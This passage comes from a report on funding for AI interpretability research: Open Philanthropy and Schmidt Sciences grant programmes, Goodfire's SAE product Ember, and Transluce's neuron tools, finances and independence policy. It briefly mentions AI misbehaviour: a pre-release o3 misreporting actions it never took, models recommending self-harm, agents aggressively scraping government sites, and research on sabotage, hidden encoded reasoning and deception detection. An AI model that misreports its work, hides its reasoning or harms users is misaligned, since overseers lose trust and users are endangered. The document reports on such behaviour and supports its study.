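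| Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy | Harvard (Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas) | $1,000,000 | Models' internal representations of users and of themselves |
| Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy | Stanford (Christopher Potts) | $743,500 | Interpretability research |
| Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy | Leap Laboratories | $230,000 | Model-agnostic interpretability |
| Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy | Neel Nanda | $70,000 | Independent interpretability research |
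| Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy | FAR AI | $50,000 | Interpretability research with Alex Tamkin |

The dated grants total about $311,000 in 2023 and $1.84 million in 2024, but this apparent sharp rise after Anthropic's first paper is uncertain. Bau's grant accounts for about 60 per cent of the 2024 total, and the undated grants are worth more than all the dated ones combined. If Eleuther AI's award belonged to 2023, that year's total would be larger than 2024's. The table cannot show whether philanthropists gave more because of the papers.

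Of roughly $7.4 million in grants, only McGrath's $4,025 went to a project whose published description mentions sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Some of the rest surely paid for work on SAEs, because most of the descriptions are broad enough to let researchers change direction. Marks, for instance, went on to study them in Bau's laboratory. Still, these funders mostly backed researchers to work on interpretability in general, and there is little sign that they rushed to fund Anthropic's method in particular.

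### Open Philanthropy's 2025 request

Open Philanthropy's $40 million request for proposals, published in February 2025, shows its view of the method much more clearly. Open Philanthropy grouped seven of the 21 research areas under "model transparency". It put a star next to its favourite areas and a dagger next to those where it set a high bar for funding.

| Area | What Open Philanthropy wanted | Priority |
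|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Practical uses of knowledge about a model's internals | Favourite |
| Activation monitoring | Probes that catch harmful behaviour | Ordinary |
| Finding feature representations | Ways to find features, especially without SAEs | Ordinary |
| Toy models | Small networks that reproduce a puzzle from large ones | Ordinary |
| Externalizing reasoning | Models that do more of their reasoning in words | Ordinary |
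| Interpretability benchmarks | Standard tasks for comparing methods | Ordinary |
| More transparent architectures | New kinds of model that are easier to interpret | High bar |

Open Philanthropy favoured only one of these seven areas, compared with seven of the other fourteen. One of the latter seven also used knowledge of a model's internals, to estimate how often the model would misbehave in very rare situations. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund interpretability, but it preferred work such as testing whether a model could sabotage its developers without getting caught.

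Open Philanthropy's guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), calls dictionary learning with SAEs and their successors a "significant breakthrough" for identifying what a model represents. It cites both of Anthropic's papers, as well as work by Cunningham and colleagues and by OpenAI. This is direct evidence that the published results influenced a major philanthropic funder, and that the funder did not rely on Anthropic alone.

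The same passage also lists the method's faults. SAEs make reconstruction errors that seem important and persistent. It is unclear how many of their features have a single meaning, and the features may not be the smallest units the model uses. A model may also represent some concepts in ways that a single direction cannot capture. Applicants seeking funding to find features had to say which weakness of dictionary learning they would address. Open Philanthropy allowed thoughtful modifications of SAEs but generally preferred methods that differed more from them.

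Open Philanthropy called SAEs the most widely studied approach and said it wanted to avoid too much focus on a small part of the field. Its preference for other methods does not prove that it had given up on SAEs. A funder can think a method is promising and still fund other work because large laboratories are already paying for that method.

Open Philanthropy had more serious doubts about usefulness. It wrote in the guide that practical applications of interpretability had been limited, and that researchers had found few cases in which it beat black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. It cited, as one example, a study by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic in which steering with SAE features reduced bias no better than careful prompting did. It also wrote that, as far as it knew, probes had not yet proved useful for realistic oversight.

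Applicants therefore had to compare their methods with strong alternatives. Steering projects could use prompting or further training as the comparison, while monitoring projects with plenty of labelled examples had to use the model itself, trained as a classifier. Olah's 2021 description had not required this. By 2025 Open Philanthropy knew that researchers could find interpretable features, and it wanted to know when finding them was worth the effort.

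Open Philanthropy continued to fund the field partly as a long shot. Many safety techniques depend on people understanding and checking what an AI system does, and Open Philanthropy suspected that these would fail once systems became much more capable than people. It was far from confident that any existing technique would still work then, and it acknowledged that fundamental research often takes years or decades to become useful. It thought such work might still matter in time if, for example, AI took many years to become dangerously capable, society deliberately slowed its development, or AI assistants could automate some of the research. The funding also reflected familiarity, as Open Philanthropy said that its list of research areas was biased towards those its own evaluators knew and was not meant to rank the most important research.

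The outcome of the request is much less clear. Open Philanthropy published a list of recipients for the 2021 request but apparently not for this one, and its description of Potts's grant at Stanford does not connect it to either request. Good Ventures lists ten AI grants from June 2025, worth about $16.3 million in total, and none has interpretability in its title. Two of them, worth about $463,000 together, concern one of the request's favourite areas, encoded reasoning, in which a model hides meaning in its written reasoning. But these grants cover only one month, and Open Philanthropy was still considering proposals from the request in August and September. By the time it became Coefficient Giving in November, it had published its doubts about interpretability in detail but had not published the grants that resulted from the request.

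### Government funders and Schmidt Sciences

Government support has mostly not been tied to any one method. The US National Science Foundation supports the National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing service based at Northeastern and led by Bau. Researchers use it to inspect and change the activations of open models too large for their own computers. The service is as useful for probes as for SAEs, so readers can infer little from this support about the foundation's view of dictionary learning.

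The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project. In its first round, the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Assessors considered each team's capability and each idea's relevance, feasibility and originality. The funded projects range across mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, so the programme's total funding does not measure funding for interpretability.

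In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, opened two calls for proposals. One offered grants of up to $5 million for research on trustworthy AI in general. The other was a smaller pilot programme for interpretability alone, with a deadline of 26 May and decisions due that summer. For the pilot, Schmidt Sciences wanted methods that could detect when a language model was being deceptive and steer it towards honesty. Its definition of deception included stating something the model represents internally as false, leaving out information it knows the user needs, and tampering with evidence.

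Like Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences wanted methods that outperformed alternatives with no access to a model's internals. It was stricter about SAEs, excluding research on how to train them from the programme unless the research also measured the effect on monitoring or steering. Schmidt Sciences considered supervised probing the best method available for detecting deception, although nobody yet had a detector that worked in every setting. It also invited negative results showing that ordinary retraining consistently beat steering methods based on interpretability.

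Under these rules, a proposal that only repeated Anthropic's 2024 achievement on another model would not have qualified, because it would have lacked a rigorous comparison with methods that require fewer resources. Schmidt Sciences included the team's expertise among its six selection criteria, so a strong record could still help an applicant. It also said that signs of meaningful progress in the pilot might lead to a significantly larger investment.

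## Goodfire's founding, seed round and first product, 2024

Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024, nearly as much as all the individual interpretability grants listed above combined. It planned to turn sparse autoencoders (SAEs) into a tool for ordinary software developers, although nobody had yet shown that SAE features controlled a model better than simpler methods.

### The founders

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to a company profile by Mehta (2025), *Goodfire*. Ho became chief executive, Balsam chief technology officer and McGrath chief scientist. Ho had founded RippleMatch, a startup that uses AI in recruitment, and Balsam had been its first engineer. Balsam said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in summer 2024 that the release of ChatGPT had convinced him to work on reducing the risks of AI. He and Ho resigned from RippleMatch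 within a week of each other. Balsam also complained that RippleMatch could not use language models for some recruiting tasks because it could not guarantee that they were unbiased.

McGrath had worked at DeepMind since 2019 and helped found its interpretability team. He said he left in 2023, though Mehta gives March 2024. He then joined South Park Commons, a San Francisco community for people deciding what to work on next, and wrote a proposal for an interpretability business. Ho and Balsam had similar plans, and contacts in the field introduced them to McGrath.

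Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Chris Olah at OpenAI, advised the company. He had co-written an OpenAI paper on using one language model to label the neurons of another, and Goodfire needed a similar method to label its features. Early staff included Myra Deng, Liv Gorton, Nam Nguyen and Thariq Shihipar.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Ho and Balsam leave RippleMatch |
| October 2023 | Anthropic publishes *Towards Monosemanticity* |
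| 21 May 2024 | Anthropic publishes *Scaling Monosemanticity* |
| June 2024 | Ho, Balsam and McGrath found Goodfire |
| 15 August 2024 | Goodfire announces its seed round |
| 25 September 2024 | Goodfire releases a research preview |
| 23 December 2024 | Goodfire launches Ember, its first product |

The seed round came twelve weeks after the Sonnet paper, but the paper can't have been the reason the founders left their jobs. Ho had already argued in December 2023, on the online forum LessWrong, that for-profit companies could grow faster than nonprofits and bring money into AI safety from different sources. The paper could have influenced the investors and the choice of product. In the month it appeared, McGrath was still asking donors on Manifund for $10,000 to study how best to train SAEs.

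### The seed round and the Anthology Fund

Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, as Deng (2024) announced in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*. Menlo Ventures and South Park Commons, the community that McGrath had joined, also invested. The other investors were Bluebirds Capital, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures, Work-Bench and several individuals, including Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, who told listeners that he had invested a very small amount. Neither Deng nor Lightspeed gave a valuation.

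Balsam said the round was large because much of Goodfire's work would depend on computing power. McGrath gave the example of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. He said covering the three main positions in every layer would take 96 SAEs, and each might be larger than the model itself.

Menlo invested through its Anthology Fund, which it runs with Anthropic. In Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), partner Deedy Das called Goodfire one of the fund's first investments. Das described Anthropic's participation in the next round, in April 2025, as its first direct investment in another company, so Anthropic had not bought shares in the seed round and was connected to Goodfire only through the fund.

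The fund could have influenced the decision because Menlo liked the prestige of an association with Anthropic, or because Anthropic's researchers examined Goodfire's methods for Menlo and approved of them. Their approval would be evidence about the science, but Das did not say what part, if any, they played in the choice.

### Why investors and founders believed in the company

Lightspeed explained its decision to invest in *Goodfire* (2024), which starts from the description of neural networks as a new kind of software by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. An engineer can correct one line of ordinary code, but a language model has billions of interacting parameters. Lightspeed argued that developers' two ways of changing a model were unsatisfactory, because retraining is expensive and may affect the whole model, while rewriting prompts relies on trial and error. It saw features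 as a third way.

The case for that third way relied on published experiments. Lightspeed wrote that "recent research results from major AI labs" suggested that people could map a model's internal concepts and make "surgical modifications" to its behaviour. Anthropic had described Golden Gate Claude in almost the same words. Templeton and colleagues had shown that features could steer a model, but Lightspeed also credited the research with revealing the "why" behind a model's behaviour, which the researchers had mostly not worked out. Lightspeed cited no comparison of feature steering with prompting or retraining, although its argument depended on feature steering working better in at least some cases.

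McGrath told Labenz that SAEs worked "way better than it was reasonable to expect", and gave Olah and his group at Anthropic much of the credit. But he also said that an SAE's reconstruction errors could reduce performance by as much as the difference between a $10 million model and a $1 million model.

When Labenz asked what a sceptic would say, McGrath acknowledged that some other method might be better than interpretability for any given application, though he thought this very unlikely. He compared retraining to breeding wheat by trial and error, and interpretability to genetic engineering. The analogy is a good description of what interpretability might become, but it didn't show that interpretability would work better than the alternatives, and the business depended on that. McGrath described starting a company as the best way to find out whether interpretability was useful, and the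 seed investors were funding much the same experiment.

The founders' careers gave investors another reason to back Goodfire. Lightspeed stressed McGrath's research at DeepMind and the other founders' experience building a company. Deng quoted Cammarata, who called Goodfire "the best team" to connect frontier research with practical use. Cammarata advised Goodfire, which Lightspeed disclosed but Deng did not, so his praise carries less weight than an outsider's would.

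As evidence of demand, Deng cited a McKinsey survey in which 44 per cent of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence of unintended model behaviour. This is evidence that a problem exists, but not that businesses would pay for SAEs. Lightspeed expected governments to create demand by requiring companies to explain their AI systems. Das later recalled a broader belief that AI would be everywhere and people would not accept "black boxes" governing their lives. When Labenz asked what customers were likely to pay for, Balsam predicted dozens of interpretability companies, serving everyone from regulators to model developers, but did not say what customers would buy first.

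The reasons published in August 2024 for investing in Goodfire were test results, the team and a large expected market. Nobody cited the association with Anthropic, and Deng and Lightspeed did not mention Anthropic or the Anthology Fund. The test results mattered most for the choice of product, because Goodfire would have had little basis for building a company around SAEs without evidence that they worked on large models.

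### From research preview to Ember

Goodfire's research preview was a chat interface that let people see and change features in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes how McGrath's team built it. They ran a large collection of chatbot conversations through the model, recorded and shuffled its activations at layer 19, and trained an SAE on them. They used the training settings that Anthropic had published in April 2024, except for the strength of the sparsity penalty. SAEs trained on web text also produced interesting features, but these worked less well for chat. The team suspected that some features controlling a reply's style appear only on the special formatting tokens used in conversations.

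Claude then labelled the features. To test the labels, the team gave a language model one label and four texts, only one of which activated the feature. They used features with similar labels to make the test harder. The labels often distinguished even similar features but were less reliable for many of the most influential ones, which often activated on punctuation or formatting tokens. For these, Claude tended to describe the token rather than the information the model had stored there.

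Ember turned this preview into a hosted service that customers could call from their own software. Anthropic had needed only one fixed change for Golden Gate Claude, but Goodfire wanted many customers to adjust different features of the same model at once, which McGrath and Balsam considered a much harder engineering problem. Ember supported two Llama models. The table lists Goodfire's technical descriptions, the beta prices from its *Trial Pricing* and the later prices Mehta reported.

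| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer covered by the SAE | 19 | 50 |
| Features active on an average token | 91 | 121 |
| Beta price per million tokens | $0.18 | $0.88 |
| Price per million tokens, August 2025 | $0.35 | $1.90 |

A customer first had to find the right features. Goodfire's *Quickstart* gives three ways to do this:

- **Feature search** took a word or phrase, such as "pirate", and returned features whose labels had a similar meaning.
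- **Contrastive search** took two sets of conversations, such as funny and serious ones, and looked for features that distinguished them.
- **Auto Steer** took a description of the behaviour the customer wanted and chose both the features and their strengths.

*Mind the Coherence Gap*, an outside user's test of the service, reports that Auto Steer automatically generated examples with and without the desired behaviour, found the features that separated them, and searched for the best value for each feature. It then produced a short list of features and values.

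The customer could then inspect a conversation to see which features were most active, either overall or on a single token. To change the model's behaviour, they set a feature to a new value. They could also add conditions. In one of Goodfire's examples, the model's humour features increase whenever it starts talking like a pirate, and the reply stops if the pirate features become too strong. These settings did not change the underlying Llama model, and customers could save them in a file to reload later.

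SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) suggested that customers could also remove unneeded parts of a model to make it more efficient. The edits described in Goodfire's guide would not make the model more efficient, because the whole model still has to run, along with the SAE.

Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* includes an example of steering going wrong. McGrath and colleagues asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while gradually strengthening a pirate feature. At a strength of about 0.5, the answer switched fully to pirate speech. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, but at 1 many were wrong, and the model had begun to use nautical units such as knots. At 1.4 every factual claim was false. Claude, which was scoring the answers for coherence and pirate style, still gave that answer a high mark, so a customer who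 relied on the automatic score could have missed the errors.

### What customers did with Ember

At launch, Goodfire named three early users: the Japanese internet company Rakuten, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and Haize Labs, which looks for ways to make AI systems fail. It said early partners were using Ember to improve safety scores, investigate how models handle personal information, and extract scientific knowledge from specialised models, but did not give results for each partner. Mehta also reports that more than 200 researchers in 15 countries used Goodfire's tools at a hackathon in November 2024.

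One of Goodfire's worked examples detected attempts to get around the model's safety training and raised a feature for refusing requests. Another lowered features related to celebrities, after which the model described Brad Pitt only in phrases such as "a very interesting character". A third classified the sentiment of financial text with 75 per cent accuracy, using only three features. Goodfire said that such classifiers might be faster and cheaper than prompting or retraining a model, but it did not report how accurate those methods were on the same task.

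Goodfire made fairly modest claims about steering, writing that the technique "enhances rather than replaces prompting" and would be useful when prompts were not enough.

 

Ember's prices also meant that it would need a great many users to become a substantial business. Mehta reports that by August 2025 each organisation could process at most 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that used the larger model at that limit continuously for a year would have paid about $50,000. Goodfire released both SAEs openly in January 2025, so researchers with their own computers could use them without paying for the service. By February 2026, after moving towards other methods, Goodfire had retired the SAE demonstration and the programming interface.

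### Interpreting a DNA model

Goodfire's work with the Arc Institute, a nonprofit biology research organisation, gave SAEs a more promising use. Arc's Evo 2 is a model trained to predict DNA one letter at a time. Users can't ask it in English what it has learned or tell it how to behave, so prompting is a much weaker alternative to SAEs than it is with a chatbot.

Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, published in February 2025, describes an SAE trained on layer 26 of the 32-layer version of Evo 2. The training data came equally from prokaryotes, such as bacteria, and eukaryotes, such as plants and animals. The SAE expanded each activation from 4,096 numbers to 32,768 features. Some features matched stretches of DNA that encode proteins, the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, or common shapes within proteins. One matched prophages, which are viral DNA embedded in a bacterium's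 genome.

The researchers checked many of these matches against existing maps of genomes, using a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a feature's activity that falls in the right kind of region, and recall is the share of those regions that the feature finds. A feature with a precision of 0.8 that found only half of the regions would have an F1 score of about 0.62. F1 is a stricter check than Templeton and colleagues' scores for Claude, which mostly did not measure whether a feature missed examples of its concept.

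The researchers also tried the features on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in Evo 2's training data, and the features still located the coding and non-coding parts of genes. A test of the prophage feature was harder to interpret. The feature responded to fragments of viral DNA that bacteria store as a defence against future infection, but it also responded when the researchers replaced those fragments with scrambled DNA. They concluded that Evo 2 had learned to associate this part of the genome with viruses rather than memorising viral sequences. The result also means that the feature can respond where there is no viral DNA.

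Agreement with existing maps is good evidence that a feature is meaningful, but it mainly confirms what biologists already know. McGrath hoped that interpretability would eventually extract new science from such models. Goodfire had also begun trying to steer Evo 2 to design new protein structures, but it reported only early signs of success and said that steering this model was considerably more complex than steering a language model.

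Other researchers later tested the prophage feature on a larger scale, using 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026, *LAMBDA*). The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. An ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional prophage-detection tool scored about 0.79. The single feature came impressively close to the classifier trained for the task, but a biologist looking for prophages would still have done better with the conventional tool.

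## Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory funded by donors

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024 to make public tools for understanding AI systems. The laboratory sold no shares, but in its first seven months it raised almost as much as Goodfire did in its seed round. Transluce did not build its first tools on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so its funding is a useful test of whether interpretability funders favored work that used Anthropic's method.

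### The founders and their aims

Steinhardt is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and formerly worked at OpenAI, according to SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025). In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential list of research problems, with Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, both of whom later helped found Anthropic. He also co-wrote a 2022 study of how GPT-2 Small predicts which of two people's names should come next in a sentence.

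Schwettmann came from MIT, where she had co-led work on MAIA, an AI system that investigates individual neurons. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* explains that MAIA proposes inputs for a neuron, examines the resulting activations and designs new experiments. Both founders had therefore done interpretability work independent of Anthropic's dictionary-learning papers.

In their launch letter, Transluce's founders wrote that AI companies "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety" because safety can conflict with their commercial priorities. They planned to release their tools openly and apply them first to open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that outsiders could check the results. They would then work with laboratories and governments to bring private assessments up to the same standard. Unlike Goodfire, which had promised developers more control over their models,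 Transluce mainly promised the public a way to check models built by others.

The letter accompanied three releases: descriptions of a model's neurons, an interface called Monitor for inspecting and changing those neurons, and "investigator agents", which search for prompts that make a model behave in a chosen way. The agents need only a model's outputs, so they can also test private models.

### The first donations

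Siviq, a website that presents nonprofits' tax filings, gives Transluce's accounts for 29 May to 31 December 2024. That period begins eight days after Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, so the founders had almost certainly planned the laboratory before they read the paper.

| First tax year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Donations | $6,870,000 |
| Revenue from services | $0 |
| Total spending | $1,695,493 |
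| Spending on pay and benefits | $788,939 |
| Spending on information technology | $482,543 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $5,214,033 |

Transluce had seven employees that year and ended it with enough money to keep spending at the same rate for about 21 more months. Donors had placed no restrictions on the remaining money.

The public filing omits the donors' names. In *Our Purpose*, Transluce thanks Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit that helps people start AI safety organisations, for their support, but gives no amounts. Mike McCormick, the founder of Halcyon Futures, was one of Transluce's directors in 2024.

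American charities must report how far each large private donor's gifts exceed 2 per cent of the charity's total support. For Transluce, that threshold was about $138,000. Its filing reported an excess of $161,901, exactly what a single gift of $300,000 would produce. The rule exempts gifts from governments and other public charities. If none of the remaining $6.57 million had been exempt, it would have had to come from at least 48 donors giving no more than $138,000 each. Most of it therefore probably came through other charities, which can include donor-advised funds, accounts that many wealthy people use for giving.

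### Describing every neuron in Llama 3.1

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They adapted the OpenAI method that Goodfire's adviser Nick Cammarata had helped develop. Much as Cunningham and colleagues had, they scored each description by how well a second model, the simulator, could use it to predict the neuron's activity on new text. The model that wrote the descriptions, the explainer, made 25 attempts for each neuron, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. These neurons can have positive or negative values, so the researchers described the two extremes separately. Scoring so many attempts with a large simulator would have been slow and expensive, so they trained a small one for the task.

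The repeated attempts matter because the explainer often misses the pattern. One of its descriptions of a neuron in the last layer was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01. Another, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

To compare the automatic descriptions with human ones, one of the researchers spent six hours describing 100 randomly chosen neurons. The researcher could see the simulator's scores and revise each description, and made about three attempts per neuron on average. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for the human ones, and did better on 75 of the 100 neurons.

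The machine had more attempts, and the simulator had been trained on descriptions much like the machine's. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with a larger Llama model that had no special training for the task. The average score fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones. The automatic descriptions still scored slightly higher, but the drop shows that the scores depend heavily on the simulator.

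The descriptions are also limited as a tool for finding errors. The researchers scored them mostly on texts that strongly activated the neuron, but neurons with a large influence on an answer were sometimes only moderately active. A description may not fit what a neuron is doing at that level of activity, and it doesn't explain how the model uses the neuron to reach its answer.

### Why Transluce chose neurons

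Choi and colleagues cited Anthropic's work on SAEs. They wrote that their method could also describe SAE features, but that they had found neurons useful without the extra computing needed to train SAEs. The database cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron. McGrath, by contrast, had said that covering the main positions in every layer of a similar Llama model would take 96 SAEs.

This seems to conflict with *Towards Monosemanticity*, which found the typical neuron impossible to interpret, but both results could be right. *Towards Monosemanticity* rated neurons across their whole range of activity, while Choi and colleagues concentrated on the highest activity, where a clear pattern is more likely. A neuron with a good description may still respond to other things. The models were also very different in size.

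Choi and colleagues thought that even this mixing of concepts could be informative. They found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and suggested that studying neurons where concepts overlap might help explain a model's mistakes. That same month, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, took nearly the opposite view in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, arguing that neurons usually have no simple interpretation and describing SAE features instead.

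### Finding the neurons behind an error

Monitor put the descriptions to use. A user asks Llama a question, looks at groups of neurons involved in the answer, and strengthens or suppresses a group to see whether the answer changes.

In Transluce's best-known example, Llama said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, a mistake many language models made in 2024. Monitor pointed to neurons associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. These associations could plausibly explain the error, because September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the researchers suppressed these neurons, without retraining the model or rewording the question, Llama correctly answered that 9.8 was larger.

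A user described a similar repair in a comment on the launch letter. Llama had answered that "berry" has no r's, and Monitor showed neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the correct answer, two. This suggests that someone outside Transluce could use Monitor to form a sensible hypothesis about an error and test it. But one corrected answer doesn't show how often the repair would work, or whether it would damage answers about India or money.

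Monitor sometimes failed to find informative groups of neurons, and a developer who only wanted the right answer could have tried a clearer question first. Monitor was mainly useful for diagnosis, because prompting can correct a mistake without revealing that the model had confused a decimal with a date.

Transluce kept working on neurons, and in November 2025 it published *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, on tracing a model's computations through its neurons. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who had funded McGrath's SAE project, later praised Transluce for arguing that neurons work fine for this, with "no need for fancy things like transcoders". Transcoders, which are related to SAEs, learn to imitate part of a model's computation.

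### From neurons to behaviour

Transluce had studied models' outward behaviour from the start, and this gradually took up more of its published work. In April 2025 it reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 repeatedly invented actions it claimed to have taken for users. Transluce also developed a training method that rewards investigator agents for finding rare but realistic failures. Among other failures, the agents found that some open-weight models could recommend self-harm to users.

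Transluce's main software product, Docent, analyses transcripts, which record what AI agents do during a task. Transcripts can be far too long and numerous for people to read, so Docent uses language models to search them and summarise patterns. Because it doesn't need access to activations, it is not an interpretability tool in the sense used here, but it serves the related purpose of explaining why a system failed.

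Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) uses Docent to examine why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex had scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents complete computing tasks. Transluce reran the test and found a gap of 11.4 points. The test's instructions did not mention a time limit, and Docent's analysis suggested that the newer model was running out of time. This happened in 49 per cent of its runs, compared with 29 per cent of the older model's.

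On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher. That supports the explanation, but those tasks may also have suited the newer model for other reasons. Rerunning the test with a longer time limit would check the explanation more directly. Even so, Docent found a likely cause in under an hour. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have concluded that the newer model was less capable.

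By November 2026, Transluce's *Research* page listed 16 publications for that year. Six were about evaluations, five about training models to oversee other models, and five about incidents involving AI agents on the public internet. Only one title, *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*, clearly referred to a model's internal activity. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Titles are a crude measure, but a donor reading the list would probably have seen Transluce as an evaluator that also did interpretability.

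The incident investigations, which began in September 2026, were the furthest from Transluce's original work on neurons. One reported that AI agents had apparently used aggressive techniques to get public data from American and Canadian government websites. Three of the five investigations were posts on a volunteer blog, and in two of those the model and its operator were unknown.

### The appeal for $11 million

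In December 2025 Transluce set out to raise $11 million, including $2 million through Manifund. Its Manifund appeal gave the budget in percentages, which would come to the following amounts if Transluce met the target.

| Purpose | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding existing research, with more engineers and ten times the computing budget | 60% | $6.6 million |
| Evaluating new models and urgent risks, such as deception and harm to children | 15% | $1.65 million |
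| Standards, public accountability and advice to governments | 10% | $1.1 million |
| New research, such as how several AI systems might fail together | 10% | $1.1 million |
| Office, legal and other overheads | 5% | $0.55 million |

The first category combined interpretability with Docent and the investigator agents, so donors could not tell how much of their money would pay for interpretability.

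Transluce argued that people cannot keep up with the volume of data that AI systems produce, but that specialised AI tools could read it for them. It wanted to build these tools with donations so that it could develop them openly and put the public interest ahead of commercial incentives. It also said that more than 25 organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used Docent, and that Anthropic had used it in safety analysis before releasing Claude 4.

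Earned revenue made up about 20 per cent of Transluce's funding by then, up from nothing in 2024. Transluce hoped that donations would give it time to build a sustainable business from this revenue, and would later subsidise public work that customers would not pay for. It said that most forms of failure would look like moderate success, such as building useful tools that did not fundamentally change how people understand AI.

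The appeal also relied on reputation, listing the founders' achievements and naming Yoshua Bengio and Percy Liang as advisers. It cited Liang among the leading researchers who had publicly endorsed the laboratory, but he had supervised Steinhardt's doctorate, so his support was less independent than it might appear.

### What Transluce accepts from AI companies

Donors who want independent oversight need to know whether the overseer depends on the companies it studies. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, unrestricted personal donations from Anthropic employees made up 32 per cent of its revenue in 2025, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6 per cent. Transluce received no money directly from AI developers, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind apparently did not pay for Docent that year.

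The policy, updated in November 2026, permits money from AI developers but adds several safeguards:

- **Control:** Transluce refuses funding that would give the funder editorial control or put a subject off limits.
- **Paid evaluations:** It may accept them but must disclose the payment. It had carried out none by the date of the update.
- **Computing:** It may accept free computing from a developer and must disclose this in any research that uses it.
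- **Staff:** People with a significant financial interest in a developer, directly or through a spouse or dependant, cannot evaluate that developer's systems.
- **Shares:** Transluce itself does not hold shares in AI developers.

Transluce took the same approach in its pilot at OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot as unpaid, with OpenAI covering computing costs.

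These rules are quite strong, and publishing the percentages lets readers judge the risk. But Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for the company when they gave. Someone who had left Anthropic but still owned many of its shares would not appear in the 32 per cent, despite having much the same financial interest. The policy also sets no limit on employees' donations. METR, another nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps such donations below half of its funding and excludes senior decision-makers, according to Elizabeth Barnes's *quick takes*.

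Transluce designed the policy to meet AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's December 2025 standard for independent evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. Meeting AEF-1 is therefore weaker evidence of independence than meeting a standard written by someone else.

### What the donors were paying for

Transluce published no results before October 2024, so anyone who gave before then was relying on the founders' plans and earlier research. These donors had evidence beyond the founders' prestige, because Steinhardt and Schwettmann had already done closely related work. That work was good evidence that they could build tools for studying neurons, but much weaker evidence that those tools would help the public hold AI companies to account.

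These early donors could reasonably have thought they were funding interpretability, since two of the three launch releases dealt with neurons. A year later, though, Transluce's fundraising appeal was mainly for independent oversight, with interpretability as one way to achieve it. Nanda's comment on the appeal began with Docent, and Ethan Perez of Anthropic began his with investigator agents and automated testing. Both also praised Transluce's interpretability research, but neither treated it as the only reason to give.

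Dictionary learning probably did not attract the donors, because Transluce had explained at its launch why it preferred neurons. Anthropic's publicity may still have made them more interested in interpretability generally. The company's commercial success had a clearer effect, since its employees paid for almost a third of Transluce's 2025 budget from their personal wealth. That year, Transluce was arguing that neurons could do the job of Anthropic's more elaborate tools.

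## Early 2025: disappointing tests and Goodfire's $50 million round

Between January and March 2025, researchers compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with methods that need less computation, and SAEs did worse in most of the tests. Such comparisons had been missing when Goodfire raised its seed round. On 17 April, Goodfire nevertheless announced a $50 million Series A, about seven times the size of the seed round, with Anthropic among the investors. The unfavourable tests covered only some uses of SAEs, so they weakened the case for some of Goodfire's plans more than for others.

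### Steering compared with prompting

Ember, Goodfire's product, let customers steer a model by changing its features. In January, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of steering with the alternatives. The researchers used two of Google's Gemma 2 models and the free Gemma Scope SAEs, and took 500 concepts from the features' published labels for each of four layers. Each method had to bring a concept into the model's answers to ten ordinary instructions. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that worked best on five of the instructions, and scored it on the other five.

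A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

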